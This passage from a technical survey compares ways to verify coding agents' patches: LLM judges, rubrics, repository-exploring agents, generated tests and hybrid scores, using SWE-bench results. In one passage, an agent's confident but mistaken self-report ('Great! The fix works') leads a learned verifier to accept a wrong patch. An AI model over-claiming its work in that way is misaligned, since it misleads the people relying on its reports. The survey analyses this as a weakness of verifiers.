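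To choose among many attempts, the method runs a tournament. It first compares each attempt with two others, placing it first in one comparison and second in the other, because judges can favor a position. It then compares the leaders with all the rest, which takes far fewer comparisons than matching every pair.

For SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues used three candidates per issue, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The final choices solved 78.2% of issues, compared with these alternatives:

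| How to choose the patch | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Pick one of the three at random | 76.1% |
| Always take Claude Opus 4.5's patch | 76.8% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 78.2% |
| Always find a correct patch if there is one | 84.4% |

The verifier's picks solved 2.1 percentage points more issues than random picks, a quarter of the possible 8.3-point gain. Always taking Opus's patch is a better baseline, because the models' overall success rates are public. The verifier beat that baseline by 1.4 points, or seven issues out of 500. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the benchmark's own tests give the wrong result on more than seven patches.

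### Less to gain from better agents

Selection can help only on issues where some candidates are right and others wrong. A better agent more often gets every candidate right, so fewer such issues remain.

| Verifier | Candidates per issue | Without selection | With selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym's verifier | 16 from one model | 20.6% | 32.0% | 11.4 |
| SWE-RM | 32 from Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | 62.0% | 10.4 |
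| SWE-RM | 32 from Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0% | 74.6% | 7.6 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 3 from three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 2.1 |

The last row has far fewer candidates than the others, which also limits the gain. SWE-RM's two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same verifier and number of candidates. The gain there is smaller for the stronger agent. Switching to a newer model can help more than selecting among patches. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6-sol solved 81.5% of the same benchmark without tests or selection, more than Kwok and colleagues achieved by choosing among three older models' patches.

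Verifiers can help more where agents' results still vary. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, LLM-as-a-Verifier chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 and raised its success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier achieved 38% of the possible improvement. Because all five attempts came from the same model, none of this gain came from favoring a stronger model.

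As agents improve, it also becomes more likely that a patch the verifier rejects is correct. Suppose a verifier with about R4P's overall accuracy accepts 72% of correct patches and rejects 72% of wrong ones. If 80% of an agent's patches are correct, the verifier will reject about 22 correct patches and 14 wrong ones out of every 100, so a maintainer who discarded every rejected patch would throw away more good fixes than bad ones.

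## Does a verifier judge better when it can inspect the repository?

Access to the repository usually improves a verifier's results by a few percentage points, but much of the accuracy in the best published results seems to come from seeing the reference patch, which is available for training tasks but not for live issues.

### What a patch leaves out

A method in Django that prints the last two digits of a year gave the wrong result for years before 1000. Two agents proposed different fixes, slightly rewritten here:

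```python
# Patch 1
padded = format(self.data.year, "04d")
return padded[-2:]

# Patch 2
last_two = self.data.year % 100
return "%02d" % last_two
```

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) uses this pair to show how a wrong patch can look right. Patch 1 crashes because it passes a number to `format`, and Django's `dateformat.py` defines its own `format` that expects a date. The patch doesn't show that definition, so both patches seem correct if one assumes the call is to Python's built-in `format`, which would turn the year 476 into "0476", ending in "76". A model that didn't look up the definition declared the patches equivalent, while an agent that searched the file for it found the mistake.

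A patch also doesn't show whether the failing code calls the function that the patch corrects, or whether other modules depend on the old behavior. Suppose a function returns `None` when it finds nothing, and a patch makes it return an empty list. That could fix the reported crash but break a caller that checks for `None`.

Automatically adding code to the model's input doesn't solve the problem. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated code review, standard search methods mostly retrieved snippets unrelated to the issue under review. The models then reliably caught only what the patch itself revealed, such as spelling and style errors. An agent can instead look up a definition when it needs one.

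Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's GPT-5 code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code. Because the reviewer gained both abilities at once, the result doesn't show how much reading alone would have helped.

### A checklist written from the repository

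Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, split the work between two models. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a checklist, or rubric, usually with more than 20 criteria. These cover four areas:

- The patch edits the right places and changes no more than it needs to.
- It does what the issue asks.
- It doesn't weaken tests, add dependencies or alter unrelated code.
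- The changed code should behave correctly when it runs.

GPT-5 then reads the issue, the rubric and a candidate patch, and marks each criterion as met or not. It doesn't see the repository. Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential), and the patch's score is:

Score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

If a patch meets criteria with weights of 3 and 2 but fails another with a weight of 3, its score is 5/8, or about 0.63.

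One rubric penalized a poor fix to matplotlib, a plotting library. Saving a figure with tight margins could crash if the figure contained an inset, a small plot inside a larger one. A candidate patch prevented the crash by giving the inset a box of zero size. The patch passed the withheld tests, but it made the layout ignore the inset and could misplace it in the saved figure. The rubric required the fix to preserve the inset's position and size, so the patch lost points. The same rubric also required the patch to set a particular attribute in a particular method, so a correct fix implemented differently would have lost points too.

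Raghavendra and colleagues compared rubrics with other ways of choosing among 16 patches for each SWE-bench Verified issue. The patches came from two open models. For the test method, the agent wrote tests for each issue and ran them on every patch. For the similarity method, the agent wrote its own fix, and GPT-5 rated how closely each patch resembled that fix.

| How to choose the patch | Issues solved, Qwen3-32B | Issues solved, Qwen3-Coder-30B |
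|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Take the patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Agent-written tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent-written patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 reads only the issue and the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Always find a correct patch if there is one | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric achieved about 60% of the possible improvement over picking a patch at random. It cost less than the other methods that used an agent: $0.29 per issue for all 16 patches, versus $0.52 for tests and $0.74 for similarity. However, the tests came from a 2025 model, and test writing has improved considerably since then, so rubrics may no longer have the same lead.

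To find out how much the repository contributed, Raghavendra and colleagues also had Sonnet write rubrics from the issue alone. The success rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's, or 20 and 7 issues out of 500. For Qwen3-32B, a rubric written without the repository was no better than having GPT-5 judge each patch without a rubric. For Qwen3-Coder, the rubric kept most of its lead over that judge, so the checklist format itself seems to have helped. Qwen3-Coder's seven-issue drop may also be due to chance.

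A poor rubric can be worse than none. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the rubrics for its own patches, the patches GPT-5 chose solved about 45% of the issues, compared with 50.2% when GPT-5 had no rubric.

### When the rubric and the tests disagree

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 7,291 SWE-bench Verified patches from 15 systems. The agent that wrote the rubrics had only a copy of the source code, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues' agent worked inside the benchmark's prepared environments, so Gerek and colleagues' setup is closer to working with a repository that won't build. They used the reference patch only for its length, which determined the number of criteria. A live issue, which has no reference patch, would need another way to set that number.

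The rubric's AUC, computed separately for each of the 400 issues that had both passing and failing patches, averaged 0.826. Unlike a pooled AUC, this average reflects only comparisons between patches for the same issue. The rubric ranked every passing patch above every failing one on 109 of the issues and did no better than guessing on 35.

Even so, 0.826 probably overstates how well the rubric would choose among patches by a single strong agent. The 15 systems ranged from weak to strong, and failing patches from stronger systems scored higher than failing patches from weaker ones. On average, passing patches outscored failing ones by 0.48 for the weakest system but only 0.06 for the strongest. Some of the rubric's apparent accuracy may therefore come from detecting which patches came from weaker agents.

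The average score was 0.836 for patches that passed the withheld tests and 0.513 for those that failed. Gerek and colleagues counted a disagreement when a failing patch scored at least 0.836 or a passing patch scored at most 0.513. This happened for 17.9% of the failing patches and 7.8% of the passing ones. They examined some of these cases in detail, and sometimes the rubric was right and sometimes the tests were:

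- **Django's date widget.** This is the issue whose withheld test requires the unmentioned string "0-0-0". Of the 15 patches, 13 handled an oversized date as the widget already handled other invalid dates. Nine of those changed only the widget's file, and all nine got a perfect rubric score, but none of the 15 passed the test. Here the rubric's verdict is more reasonable.
- **Sorting and grouping in Django.** A patch that passed the tests also removed behavior that database queries with an explicit sort order depend on. One criterion correctly caught this. The patch scored only 0.083, though, largely because other criteria required the reference patch's approach or because the judge misread the code.
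- **A broken line in Astropy.** A patch to this astronomy library added a badly indented line, so the code failed on import. It still scored 0.943. A simple syntax checker might have caught the mistake without a working environment.
- **File permissions in Django.** Four patches made the same effective change as the reference patch and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24, so the judge contradicted itself.

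These cases don't show which side is right more often. Raghavendra and colleagues tried to estimate this for patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. For a sample of 100 issues, they gave GPT-5 the reference patch and the withheld tests and had it review the criteria that such patches had failed. It rated 54% of those failures as useful criticism, such as a missed root cause or an unhandled edge case, and the other 46% as unhelpful, often because a criterion demanded one particular solution. GPT-5 had also graded the patches originally, so it was partly checking its own work. The useful criticism also includes complaints about unnecessary edits, so some of the 54% may concern patches that were correct.

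The score also depends on which rubric the agent writes. When Gerek and colleagues generated new rubrics for 100 issues, the score of the same patch changed by about 0.11 on average. A fixed cutoff such as 0.7 would therefore accept some patches under one rubric and reject them under another, so it is safer to compare patches scored under the same rubric.

### Questions about the repository

Dockerless, Zeng and colleagues' verifier, explores the repository before giving a verdict, but it starts from the reference patch. It works in three steps, all using the same 9-billion-parameter model:

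1. The model reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions. They might ask where a fix should take effect, what the corrected code should do, which tests would confirm it, or what else could break.
2. For each question, a separate run of the model, called a sub-agent, searches the code with read-only commands. It returns an answer with file names and line numbers.
3. The model reads the issue, the reference patch, the candidate patch and the answers, then outputs 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. The probabilities of these two tokens give the score, as in the YES/NO design.

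One issue concerned the color of the small multiplier, such as "1e6", that matplotlib prints beside an axis. The reference patch first stored the right color in a variable, while a candidate patch chose it within a single expression. Simplified, the two looked like this:

```python
# Reference patch
if label_color == "inherit":
    color = tick_color
else:
    color = label_color
offset_text.set(color=color)

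# Candidate patch
offset_text.set(
    color=tick_color if label_color == "inherit" else label_color
)
```

The candidate patch passed the withheld tests. Its text similarity to the reference patch was only 0.468, and the DeepSWE Verifier, a trained model that doesn't inspect the repository, scored it 0.035. Dockerless scored it 0.996. Its sub-agents' evidence confirmed that the fix covered both the x-axis and the y-axis and still distinguished between inherited and explicit colors. Zeng and colleagues don't report Dockerless's score without this evidence, so a model given only the two patches might also have recognized them as equivalent.

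### How much the search contributes

Zeng and colleagues tested Dockerless on 500 patches from SWE-bench Verified and 276 from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, a multilingual collection. Half of the patches in each set were correct. They compared it with four trained verifiers and four general models that they simply prompted for a verdict.

| Verifier | Had the reference patch | AUC, SWE-bench Verified | AUC, multilingual set |
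|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | Yes | 0.810 | 0.721 |
| Dockerless, no questions | Yes | 0.783 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 0.759 | 0.595 |
| GLM-5 | Yes | 0.732 | 0.625 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Yes | 0.707 | 0.639 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 0.694 | 0.585 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | Not stated | 0.667 | 0.629 |
| R2E-Gym Verifier | Not stated | 0.643 | 0.551 |
| SWE-Gym Verifier | Not stated | 0.610 | 0.537 |
| OpenHands Critic | Not stated | 0.486 | 0.522 |

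Dockerless leads the best of the four trained verifiers by 0.143 on SWE-bench Verified, but the comparison is probably unequal. Zeng and colleagues don't say what input the trained verifiers received, and SWE-Gym's was designed to judge an attempt without a reference patch. If the others also ran without one, only Dockerless could compare each candidate with a known solution, and the trained verifiers had to infer what a correct fix would look like.

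The comparison with the general models is fairer, since they too received the issue, the reference patch and the candidate. Dockerless leads GPT-5.4 by 0.051. Dockerless scored 0.783 without questions, and therefore without searching the repository, so exploration accounts for 0.027, about half of that lead. The rest probably comes from its training on thousands of patches labeled by tests. Exploration accounts for less than a fifth of its lead over the best trained verifier.

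Even the 0.027 gain is uncertain. AUC was highest with four questions, then fell to 0.796 with six and rose to 0.803 with eight. Zeng and colleagues chose the range of two to four questions using the same patches that produced the headline result, so the gain may be slightly overstated. They didn't repeat the test on the multilingual set, where Dockerless leads the general models by a wider margin.

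The design may also limit what the search can find, because neither the model that writes the questions nor the sub-agents see the candidate patch. They can establish what a correct fix needs to do, but they can't investigate anything unusual in the candidate. In the Django example, they would have looked up `format` only if the reference patch or the issue had suggested it.

Ugare and Chandra's agents judged 200 candidate patches by comparing each with the reference patch. One coding agent wrote all the patches, and half were correct. The judging agents that explored the repository could also read the withheld tests.

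| How the model judged the patch | Correct verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Correct verdicts, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the issue and the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One answer, with the full edited files added | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Free exploration of the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploration with a required form | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Free exploration was hardly better than reading the edited files, and for Opus it was half a point worse. The required form helped more. It made the agent state what each patch changes and trace each test through both versions of the code before giving a verdict, which took about twice as many steps. Without the form, an agent with access to the repository may guess what a function does from its name. Ugare and Chandra didn't test the form without repository access, so some of the gain may come from more careful reasoning alone.

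### Judging without the reference patch

Dockerless needs a reference patch, so it suits training tasks but can't choose among patches for a live issue. An agent that searches the repository without a reference patch tends to accept too many wrong patches.

In *Agentic Interpretation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents judge patches when they can read the repository and the withheld tests but can't run anything. They used recent repositories to reduce the chance that the models had seen the developers' fixes in training. The first set contained 64 correct and 64 wrong patches. The published scores imply that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 60 of the correct patches but rejected only 29 of the wrong ones. GLM-5 also accepted 60 correct patches but rejected only 10 wrong ones. On a second set of longer tasks, Opus judged 65.5% of the patches correctly, while GLM-5 did slightly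 worse than guessing.

He and colleagues then added a program called AGINT that controls when the agent may give a verdict. The agent has to examine a sample of the tests, cite the relevant code for each one, and record whether it expects the test to pass. AGINT prevents the agent from accepting a patch if it has recorded an expected failure. AGINT raised GLM-5's accuracy on the first set from 54.7% to 63.0%, mainly because GLM-5 rejected more wrong patches. Opus improved only from 69.5% to 70.8%, and He and colleagues don't claim that AGINT had an effect on Opus.

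He and colleagues also tried the form that Ugare and Chandra designed. With it, 68.8% of Opus 4.8's verdicts on the first set were correct, compared with the 93.0% that Ugare and Chandra reported for the older Opus 4.5. The missing reference patch probably explains part of this gap, but He and colleagues also chose harder patches, mostly for issues that some agents had solved and others hadn't. A figure near 70% is more realistic for a maintainer with a live issue, though even that may be too high because these agents could read tests that a live issue doesn't have.

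## What is gained by combining generated tests with a learned score?

Generated tests and a learned score each raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved by one 2025 agent's patches from 34.4% to about 43%, and together they raised it to 51.0%. More than half of the gain from adding tests to the learned score came from the repositories' own regression tests. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for the strongest agents and verifiers of 2026.

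### Two verifiers, one set of patches

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent and both kinds of verifier from open Qwen models. The agent wrote 26 patches for each SWE-bench Verified issue, and at least one was correct for 64.4% of the issues. Both verifiers chose from the same patches, so their results are directly comparable.

The test writer is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 2,203 test-writing trajectories by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It explores the repository, reads some existing tests, and writes a script of ten tests meant to cover different inputs and edge cases. The test verifier keeps the patches that do best on the repository's regression tests, then picks the one that passes the most generated tests.

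The learned verifier follows SWE-Gym's YES/NO design. It is a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful. Its input is the agent's whole trajectory and the patch.

### Tests that cannot tell patches apart

Counting passed tests helps only if some tests treat correct and wrong patches differently. Jain and colleagues call a test distinguishing if at least one correct patch passes it and no wrong patch does, or the reverse:

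Distinguish(t) = 1 if (some wrong patch passes t) ≠ (some correct patch passes t), and 0 otherwise.

For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished correct fixes from incorrect ones. This was true for the paper's own test writer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Agentless. Many tests passed on the buggy code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Many others failed even with the reference patch, mostly because the tests themselves had bugs or crashed.

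One Django issue concerned an error message that left out the value the user had chosen. The generated script created a database table, submitted an ID that didn't exist, and looked for that ID in the error message. Most of its six cases crashed, so they gave no information about the patches. The first case also printed "Issue resolved" if Django accepted the nonexistent ID without an error, so a patch that removed the check would have passed it. A script for a SymPy issue about parsing comparisons such as `1 < 2` needed no database or settings, and it separated correct code from wrong code.

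The 20% figure probably understates how useful the tests were. A test that accepts every correct patch and rejects 15 of 16 wrong ones doesn't count as distinguishing, because one wrong patch passes. The definition also becomes harder to meet as the number of patches grows.

A test that every patch fails does little harm here, because it adds nothing to any patch's count of passed tests. But if most tests give every patch the same result, many patches end up tied.

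Toxic tests do more damage. Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if at least one wrong patch passes it and no correct patch does. Such tests were rare overall, but for a few issues they made up as much as 10% of the generated tests. At that rate, a script of ten tests would contain one toxic test, which is enough to rank a wrong patch above a correct one that would otherwise have tied with it.

### A score that depends on the agent's own account

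The learned verifier gives each patch a score between 0 and 1, so exact ties are rare. Its weakness is that its input also includes what the agent wrote about its own work. Jain and colleagues trained separate verifiers with parts of the input removed to measure how much this matters.

| What the verifier reads | Correct verdicts | Issues solved, best of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
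| Patch and trajectory without the agent's written thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

They also examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to its internal calculations. The verifier answered YES for a wrong patch to a SymPy issue about group homomorphisms. The passages with the most attention included "Great! The fix works" and a list in which the agent reported reproducing the issue, fixing it and handling the edge cases.

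The table supports a weaker conclusion than Jain and colleagues' claim that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts instead of the quality of the patch. Removing the thoughts lowered the success rate by 1.4 points, or seven issues, and also removing the commands and their output lowered it by another 3.8. That output includes the results of scripts the agent ran, which are legitimate evidence. In the SymPy case, the agent's script had succeeded on two example groups, and this output was also among the passages with high attention. The attention analysis shows where the weights were largest in selected passages, but not what caused the verdict.

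The two verifiers have different weaknesses. A confident but mistaken summary can raise the learned score, but it doesn't change whether the patch passes a test. The learned verifier isn't given the tests, so a badly written one can distort only the test count.

### Adding the scores

The hybrid verifier adds the learned score to the number of generated tests passed:

H(k) = L(k) + T(k)

- L(k) is the learned score of patch k if it is among the n highest, and minus infinity otherwise, which removes the patch.
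- T(k) is the number of generated tests that patch k passes if no remaining patch does better on the regression tests, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent writes four patches, there are 200 regression tests and 10 generated tests, and n is 3. Patch D passes the same six generated tests as patch A, plus a toxic test that A fails.

| Patch | Correct? | Learned score | Regression tests passed | Generated tests passed | Hybrid score |
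|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.80 | 200 | 6 | 6.80 |
| B | No | 0.65 | 200 | 6 | 6.65 |
| C | No | 0.90 | 198 | 5 | 0.90 |
| D | No | 0.20 | 200 | 7 | removed |

D has the lowest learned score, so the top-n cut removes it. C breaks two regression tests, so its test count becomes 0. A and B tie on the generated tests, and A wins because its learned score is higher. C would have won on the learned score alone, and D on the tests alone. Without the top-n cut, D would have won with 7.20.

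The learned score never exceeds 1, so it can break a tie but can't make up for a failed test. Its only other effect is to help decide which patches survive the cut. If the learned verifier had given D a score of 0.70, the cut would have removed B instead, and D would have won with 7.70. The hybrid therefore resists a toxic test only when the learned verifier gives the wrong patch a low score.

Jain and colleagues apply the cut before comparing regression results. Otherwise, a patch that the cut removes could have the best regression result, leaving every remaining patch with a test count of 0.

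### What each part adds

A perfect verifier would have gained 30.0 points over a single attempt, from 34.4% to 64.4%. The last column shows how much of that gain each method achieved.

| How to choose among the 26 patches | Issues solved | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No choice, one attempt | 34.4% | 0% |
| Learned score only | 42.8% | 28% |
| Regression and generated tests only | 43.7% | 31% |
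| Learned score and regression tests | 47.4% | 43% |
| Hybrid with Agentless's generated tests | 48.8% | 48% |
| Hybrid without the top-n cut | 49.8% | 51% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% | 55% |
| Always find a correct patch if there is one | 64.4% | 100% |

The hybrid's gain of 16.6 points is nearly the sum of the separate gains, 8.4 and 9.3. If both verifiers had succeeded and failed on the same issues, combining them would have added little.

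But the generated tests account for less of this gain than the headline comparison suggests. Adding only the repository's developer-written regression tests to the learned score gained 4.6 points, and the generated tests added another 3.6. In a project with few tests of its own, the gain from regression tests would shrink or disappear, and the generated tests would have to check that the fix doesn't break existing behavior as well as that it works.

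Replacing Agentless's tests with those from the trained test writer added 2.2 points, or 11 issues. The top-n cut added 1.2 points, or six issues. Jain and colleagues think the cut helps by limiting the effect of toxic tests. That explanation fits the formula, but they didn't check whether those six issues had toxic tests, and a difference that small could also be due to chance.

### More tests or more candidates

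Extra computation can go into writing more patches or checking them better. Jain and colleagues compared the two options, starting from 16 candidate patches. Adding five patches raised the hybrid's success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%. Keeping the original 16 patches and running the test writer five more times raised it to 49.3%. The test runs also took considerably less computation than the patches. The two results differ by only four or five issues, so the saving in computation is the stronger reason to prefer more tests.

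More candidates eventually stop helping because an imperfect verifier keeps accepting some wrong ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for this. Suppose each attempt at an issue is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share a of correct patches and a share b of wrong ones. It then picks at random among the accepted patches, and submits nothing if it has accepted none. With N attempts:

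Success(N) = (p × a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here, s is the chance that the verifier accepts a given patch. The first factor is the share of accepted patches that are correct, given by the earlier formula. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one patch, which approaches 1 as N grows. More attempts therefore cannot raise success above the first factor.

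The next table uses the earlier example, with p at 40%, a at 80% and b at 30%. In the last column, a patch must pass two such verifiers whose mistakes are unrelated.

| Attempts | At least one is correct | Success with one verifier | Success with two verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 32% | 26% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% | 43% |
| 4 | 87% | 60% | 64% |
| 8 | 98% | 64% | 78% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 64% | 82% |

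With one verifier, success levels off at 64%, even though a correct patch is almost always available. A second verifier raises the limit to 83%, but it helps only with about four or more attempts because it also rejects more correct patches. This may explain why Jain and colleagues' separate verifiers leveled off near 43% while their hybrid kept improving. But their hybrid ranks patches instead of accepting or rejecting them, and real issues vary in difficulty, so the 64% and 83% figures don't apply directly to their results.

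With a single attempt, a verifier that rejects patches can only lower the success rate, because the benchmark counts a missing patch as a failure. Iyengar confirmed this with the attempts and learned scores that Jain and colleagues released, using 22 attempts at each of 492 issues. A single attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. Submitting it only if its learned score was at least 0.5 reduced the success rate to 25.1%.

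Iyengar's planning method therefore uses no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Its choices came within 0.3 points of the best available thresholds on average, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.6 points short. With two or more attempts, picking the patch with the highest score did better than any of the thresholds.

The method has to estimate the verifier's error rates from a sample of attempts labeled correct or wrong. A repository without adequate tests can't supply those labels automatically, so someone would have to review patches by hand or assume that error rates from other projects apply. The SWE-bench experiment used only learned scores, so it doesn't show how to divide a budget between learned scores and generated tests.

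### The hybrid with a stronger agent

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes the closest successor to this experiment. DeepSWE is a coding agent that shares its name with the task collection in SWEPATCHTEST. The developers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks. They also gave the agent a hybrid verifier of the same design, for which they trained a new learned component.

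DeepSWE solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. The hybrid raised this to 57.9% with 8 candidates and 59.0% with 16. Perfect selection among the 16 would have reached 71.0%, so the hybrid achieved 58% of the possible gain, about the same share as in the earlier experiment. Used alone, the tests and the learned score each added at least ten points, so combining them added at most about seven more, compared with 7.3 points over the better single verifier in Jain and colleagues' results.

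DeepSWE's tests and learned score helped less when the agent was much stronger. Shum and colleagues applied them separately to 32 attempts per issue by Alibaba's coding models. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts, the tests raised the success rate from 51.6% to 54.6%, and the learned score raised it to 53.2%. Qwen3-Coder-Max had a success rate of 67.0% with a single attempt. The tests raised that rate to 67.6%, but the learned score lowered it to 66.2%, and Agentless-style tests lowered it to 65.0%.

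The two verifiers each added about ten points for an agent scoring 42%, but essentially nothing for Max, which scores 67%. The learned score may have helped little because Max's trajectories are long and differ from those it was trained on. That can't explain why the tests also helped little, since running a test doesn't involve reading the trajectory. Max's wrong patches are probably subtler, and the issues where its attempts disagree are probably harder to test. Shum and colleagues didn't try combining the verifiers on Max's patches. The combination could still beat either one alone, but the separate results give little reason to expect a large gain.

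SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues' own learned verifier, reached 74.6% on those patches, so selection was still possible and the failure was specific to this pair of 2025 verifiers.

### The cost of checking

Having a learned verifier read every trajectory uses many tokens. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured token use for DeepSWE with 16 candidates. Writing the patches took about 850,000 tokens per issue. Checking them with the hybrid took about 1,035,000, of which the learned verifier used 827,000 and the test writer the rest. The learned verifier's share grows with the number of candidates, while one set of tests can serve all of them.

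Their hybrid works in four stages. A learned verifier removes half of the candidates, regression tests and then generated tests narrow down the rest, and the learned score picks the winner. LatentSift replaces the verifier in the first stage with a filter that reuses hidden states, the lists of numbers that the agent's own model computed while producing the trajectories, so the filter doesn't have to read the trajectories again.

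Han and colleagues first collected the hidden states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training trajectories for each agent. For every step of a new attempt, the filter finds the most similar state in each group and computes:

Margin = distance to the nearest failed state − distance to the nearest successful state

A positive margin means the step looks more like one from a successful attempt than a failed one. The filter averages the margins over each attempt, giving later steps more weight, separately for the agent's reasoning, its commands and the output it received. It then ranks the attempts at an issue from 0 to 1 on each of the three averages and takes each attempt's lowest rank. An attempt with ranks of 0.67, 1.00 and 0.33 gets 0.33. The filter averages this with the rank from a small trained scorer that also uses hidden states, and keeps the better half of the attempts.

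The learned verifier then scores only the candidates that remain after the tests, about four per issue. The table compares this with using a learned verifier in both the first and last stages. CWM is another open model with 32 billion parameters.

| Filter in the first stage | DeepSWE, issues solved | R2E-Gym agent, issues solved | CWM, issues solved | Tokens per issue for checking, DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
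| R2E-Gym's verifier | 58.0% | 46.6% | 53.5% | 982,000 |
| DeepSWE's verifier | 59.3% | 49.7% | 54.2% | 1,035,000 |
| AgentPRM, a verifier adapted from web agents | 59.8% | 46.6% | 53.3% | 1,023,000 |
| LatentSift | 60.1% | 47.7% | 54.2% | 392,000 |

Compared with DeepSWE's usual verifier, LatentSift cut the cost of checking fixes by 62% and was 0.8 points more accurate. The accuracy gain amounts to four issues, so the saving is the more important result. LatentSift requires access to the model's hidden states, which developers of closed models generally don't provide.

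Han and colleagues' other comparisons suggest that the first stage doesn't need a sophisticated verifier. When at least one of DeepSWE's 16 candidates for an issue was correct, a random half of them included a correct patch 93.2% of the time. The figure was 97.4% for the half chosen by the learned verifier and 97.7% for LatentSift's half. Keeping the eight attempts with the fewest steps worked about as well as filtering with each agent's usual verifier. The final success rate was 58.4% with step counts and 59.3% with the verifier for DeepSWE, and 47.6% and 46.6% for the R2E-Gym agent.

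The same hybrid also scored lower when Han and colleagues reran it, reaching 46.6% compared with the 49.4% Jain and colleagues had reported for their agent with 16 candidates. The rerun used newly generated attempts and one set of tests per issue, whereas Jain and colleagues sampled their test writer seven times. The lower score would be consistent with the earlier finding that extra tests help. But replacing R2E-Gym's learned verifier with DeepSWE's raised the rate to 49.7%, so the quality of the learned score also matters.

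### The missing experiment

No published study from 2026 appears to add generated tests to a strong learned verifier such as SWE-RM and compare the combination with each part alone. Han and colleagues come closest, but their agents and learned verifiers are fairly small open models, and they don't report how well the tests or the learned scores do alone. Raghavendra and colleagues measure tests and rubrics on the same 16 patches, but as competing methods. Shum and colleagues combine SWE-RM with test results only as a reward in reinforcement learning.

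The strongest reason to expect a gain is that test writing has improved so much. *TEX* (2026) describes a method in which several test-writing agents learn from the results of running one another's tests. The method scored 86.4% on SWT-Bench, higher than any method in the earlier table of success rates. The tests in R2E-Gym added 3.6 points even though most of them either missed the bug or failed on the correct fix. Tests that reproduce the bug more reliably should produce fewer ties, although SWEPATCHTEST showed that such tests can still misjudge patches.

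Stronger agents leave less to gain from choosing between patches. In Kwok and colleagues' experiment with patches from three models, perfect selection would have added only 8.3 points. R2E-Gym's hybrid achieved 55% of the possible gain, which would be 4.6 points here, but that share may not hold for harder choices between better patches.

The learned score may also be a less dependable tie-breaker when the candidates' scores are close. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined scores that Kwok and colleagues' method produced with GPT-5.6-luna for 36 command-line tasks on which some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. Of 180 scores, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between a task's two highest scores was 0.049, and the gap was below 0.02 for 14 tasks. The right attempt can still rank first when the gap is small, but small random changes in the score could reverse the order.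 In a hybrid, this would matter most when several patches are tied on the tests.

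## Can these verifiers replace human-written tests in training?

Learned verifiers and generated tests can partly replace human-written tests in training. In the few direct comparisons, they worked about as well as human-written tests for selecting a coding agent's training examples. As rewards in reinforcement learning, the best learned verifiers came close to real tests, but weaker ones ruined the training. All of these learned verifiers were trained on labels that came from tests.

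### Imitating a few attempts or rewarding them all

In imitation training, the verifier runs once on a fixed pool of trajectories, and the model learns to reproduce the highest-rated ones. If the verifier wrongly discards a good trajectory, the training set has one fewer example.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each issue, and every attempt's score affects what it learns. A common method called GRPO turns each score into an advantage:

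A_i = (r_i − average score in the group) / standard deviation of the scores in the group

Here r_i is the score of attempt i, and the group is all the attempts at the same issue. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at an issue, and two are correct.

| Attempt | Correct? | Advantage with perfect tests | Verifier's score | Advantage with the verifier |
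|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | +1.0 | 0.9 | +1.5 |
| B | Yes | +1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| C | No | −1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| D | No | −1.0 | 0.2 | −1.1 |

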